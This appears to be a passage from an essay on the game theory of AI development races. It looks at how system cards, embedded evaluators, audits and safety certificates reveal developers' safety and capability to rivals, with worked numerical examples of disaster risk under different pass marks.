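Reading a report also takes effort. *The Fragility of Commitment* proves that in many standard games, even a small cost of observing the leader removes the benefit of commitment. A follower that is sure what it will find has no reason to look, and a leader that expects nobody to look has no reason to keep its commitment. The benefit returns if players are not fully rational. It can also return if the follower chooses how much effort to put into observing accurately. *Sequential Contests When the Precision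 of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse 2024) finds an equilibrium with randomised choices in which commitment keeps its full value.

With more developers, small errors in observation may eliminate some equilibria but not others. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, show that in nearly all such games, small errors leave the players close to at least one outcome they could reach with perfect observation, though that outcome need not be the safest.

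Private capabilities change Bagwell's argument. B can dismiss a surprising report only if it already knows what A will do, which it can't if A's choice depends on a capability that B can't see. A report of 0.75 might then be an error, or it might come from a kind of developer that really chooses 0.75. *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information* (Maggi, 1999) studies this combination of a hidden characteristic and an unreliable report. In a race, developers are reluctant to publish because safety is linked to capability, but that link could also give their rivals a reason to read what they publish.

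### What current disclosures show to rivals

AI companies usually publish a system card with a new model. It describes how the model performed in tests of its abilities and safeguards, so rivals learn about both capability and safety. Because the model is already finished, they learn this too late to respond during its development, though it can affect what they do with their own next model.

A system card for a released model may also reveal little about what the company has built since. Fudenberg and Koh cite 2026 work by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, on the gap between deployed and internal capabilities. Rivals could learn from a report on the usual size of this gap how much a competitor might be hiding, but they couldn't learn who was ahead unless the report gave figures for each company.

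Evaluators working inside a company could see a model's capability and the company's safety conduct much earlier, while the company can still change course. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedded outside evaluators and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. What rivals learn depends on what the evaluators are allowed to share. If they can tell only the company or a government, they might prevent a disaster directly, but they wouldn't give a rival any reason to be more careful.

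The White House Accord has the same limitation. Under the four layers of safety controls and audits that Gan describes, an auditor would see whether a company follows its own safety procedures, which is information about conduct. But the companies don't have to publish the results, so their rivals may learn nothing about either safety or capability.

System cards give rivals information about both safety and capability, but only late. Evaluators and auditors can see a great deal early without rivals learning any of it. A developer can respond to a rival's caution during a race only if someone with inside access tells it something about that caution.

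### Certifying a standard

An evaluator could announce only whether a developer meets a safety standard. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, 2022) analyses this kind of disclosure in general leader-follower games. A mediator sees the leader's action and tells the follower only which range it falls in. If the ranges are unbroken and don't overlap, the leader chooses either the edge of a range or an action it might have chosen if its choice were hidden. The leader does at least as well as in its worst equilibrium with hidden choices, but no better than if the follower saw its exact choice.

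How much a safety certificate reduces risk depends on its pass mark. Suppose nobody in the race knows any capability, and again e = μ = 0.5. If an evaluator certifies safety levels of 0.75 or more, A chooses exactly 0.75, because B can't see any extra precautions and so wouldn't respond to them. B chooses 0.70, and the disaster risk is 28 percent. A pass mark of 1 lowers the risk to 6 percent, the same as publishing A's exact safety level, so a lenient certificate loses most of the benefit of visible safety.

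The category of developers without a certificate can also cause problems, because it may include careless companies that failed along with careful ones that never applied. Bizzotto and colleagues show that when a category combines low and high actions like this, the leader can be worse off than if the follower had seen nothing, because the follower may assume the less favourable action.

A certificate can also reveal capability. Suppose each developer knows only its own capability, still follows the old rule, and needs a safety level of 0.20 to be certified. With e = μ = 0.5, only developers with a capability of 0.30 or more pass. Rivals can then infer that the average capability is 0.40 among certified developers and 0.15 among uncertified ones.

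The certificate reveals less about capability if weaker developers take extra precautions to pass, and nothing about it if everyone passes. In the equilibrium where every A takes full precautions, B knows exactly how safe A is without having learned anything about its capability. A legal requirement could have the same effect at levels of enmity where some developers wouldn't take full precautions voluntarily, because meeting the standard would then show only that a developer obeys the law.

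Performance tests can reveal a certified developer's capability. If the developer scores 0.2 on a performance test and the pass mark for safety is 0.3, its capability must be at least 0.5. If rivals also expect developers to take no more precautions than they need to pass, they can conclude that its capability is exactly 0.5. An evaluator that wants to keep capability secret should therefore announce the result before rivals can test the technology. But an evaluation shortly before release may itself reveal that a model is nearly ready. Evaluators who are always in the company and report on a fixed schedule would reveal less.

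A certificate could work even in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing race, where a firm's capability shows whether it has held back. The evaluator would need continuous access to the firm's internal systems but would announce only whether its capability had passed the safety threshold. Two firms that start at the threshold are pacing as long as they stay on it, and a firm that goes faster crosses it immediately. Rivals would therefore learn of cheating as quickly as if they could see the firm's exact capability. A firm below the threshold could keep its position secret for a while, but rivals would expect it to reach the threshold because advancing that far is profitable and poses no danger.
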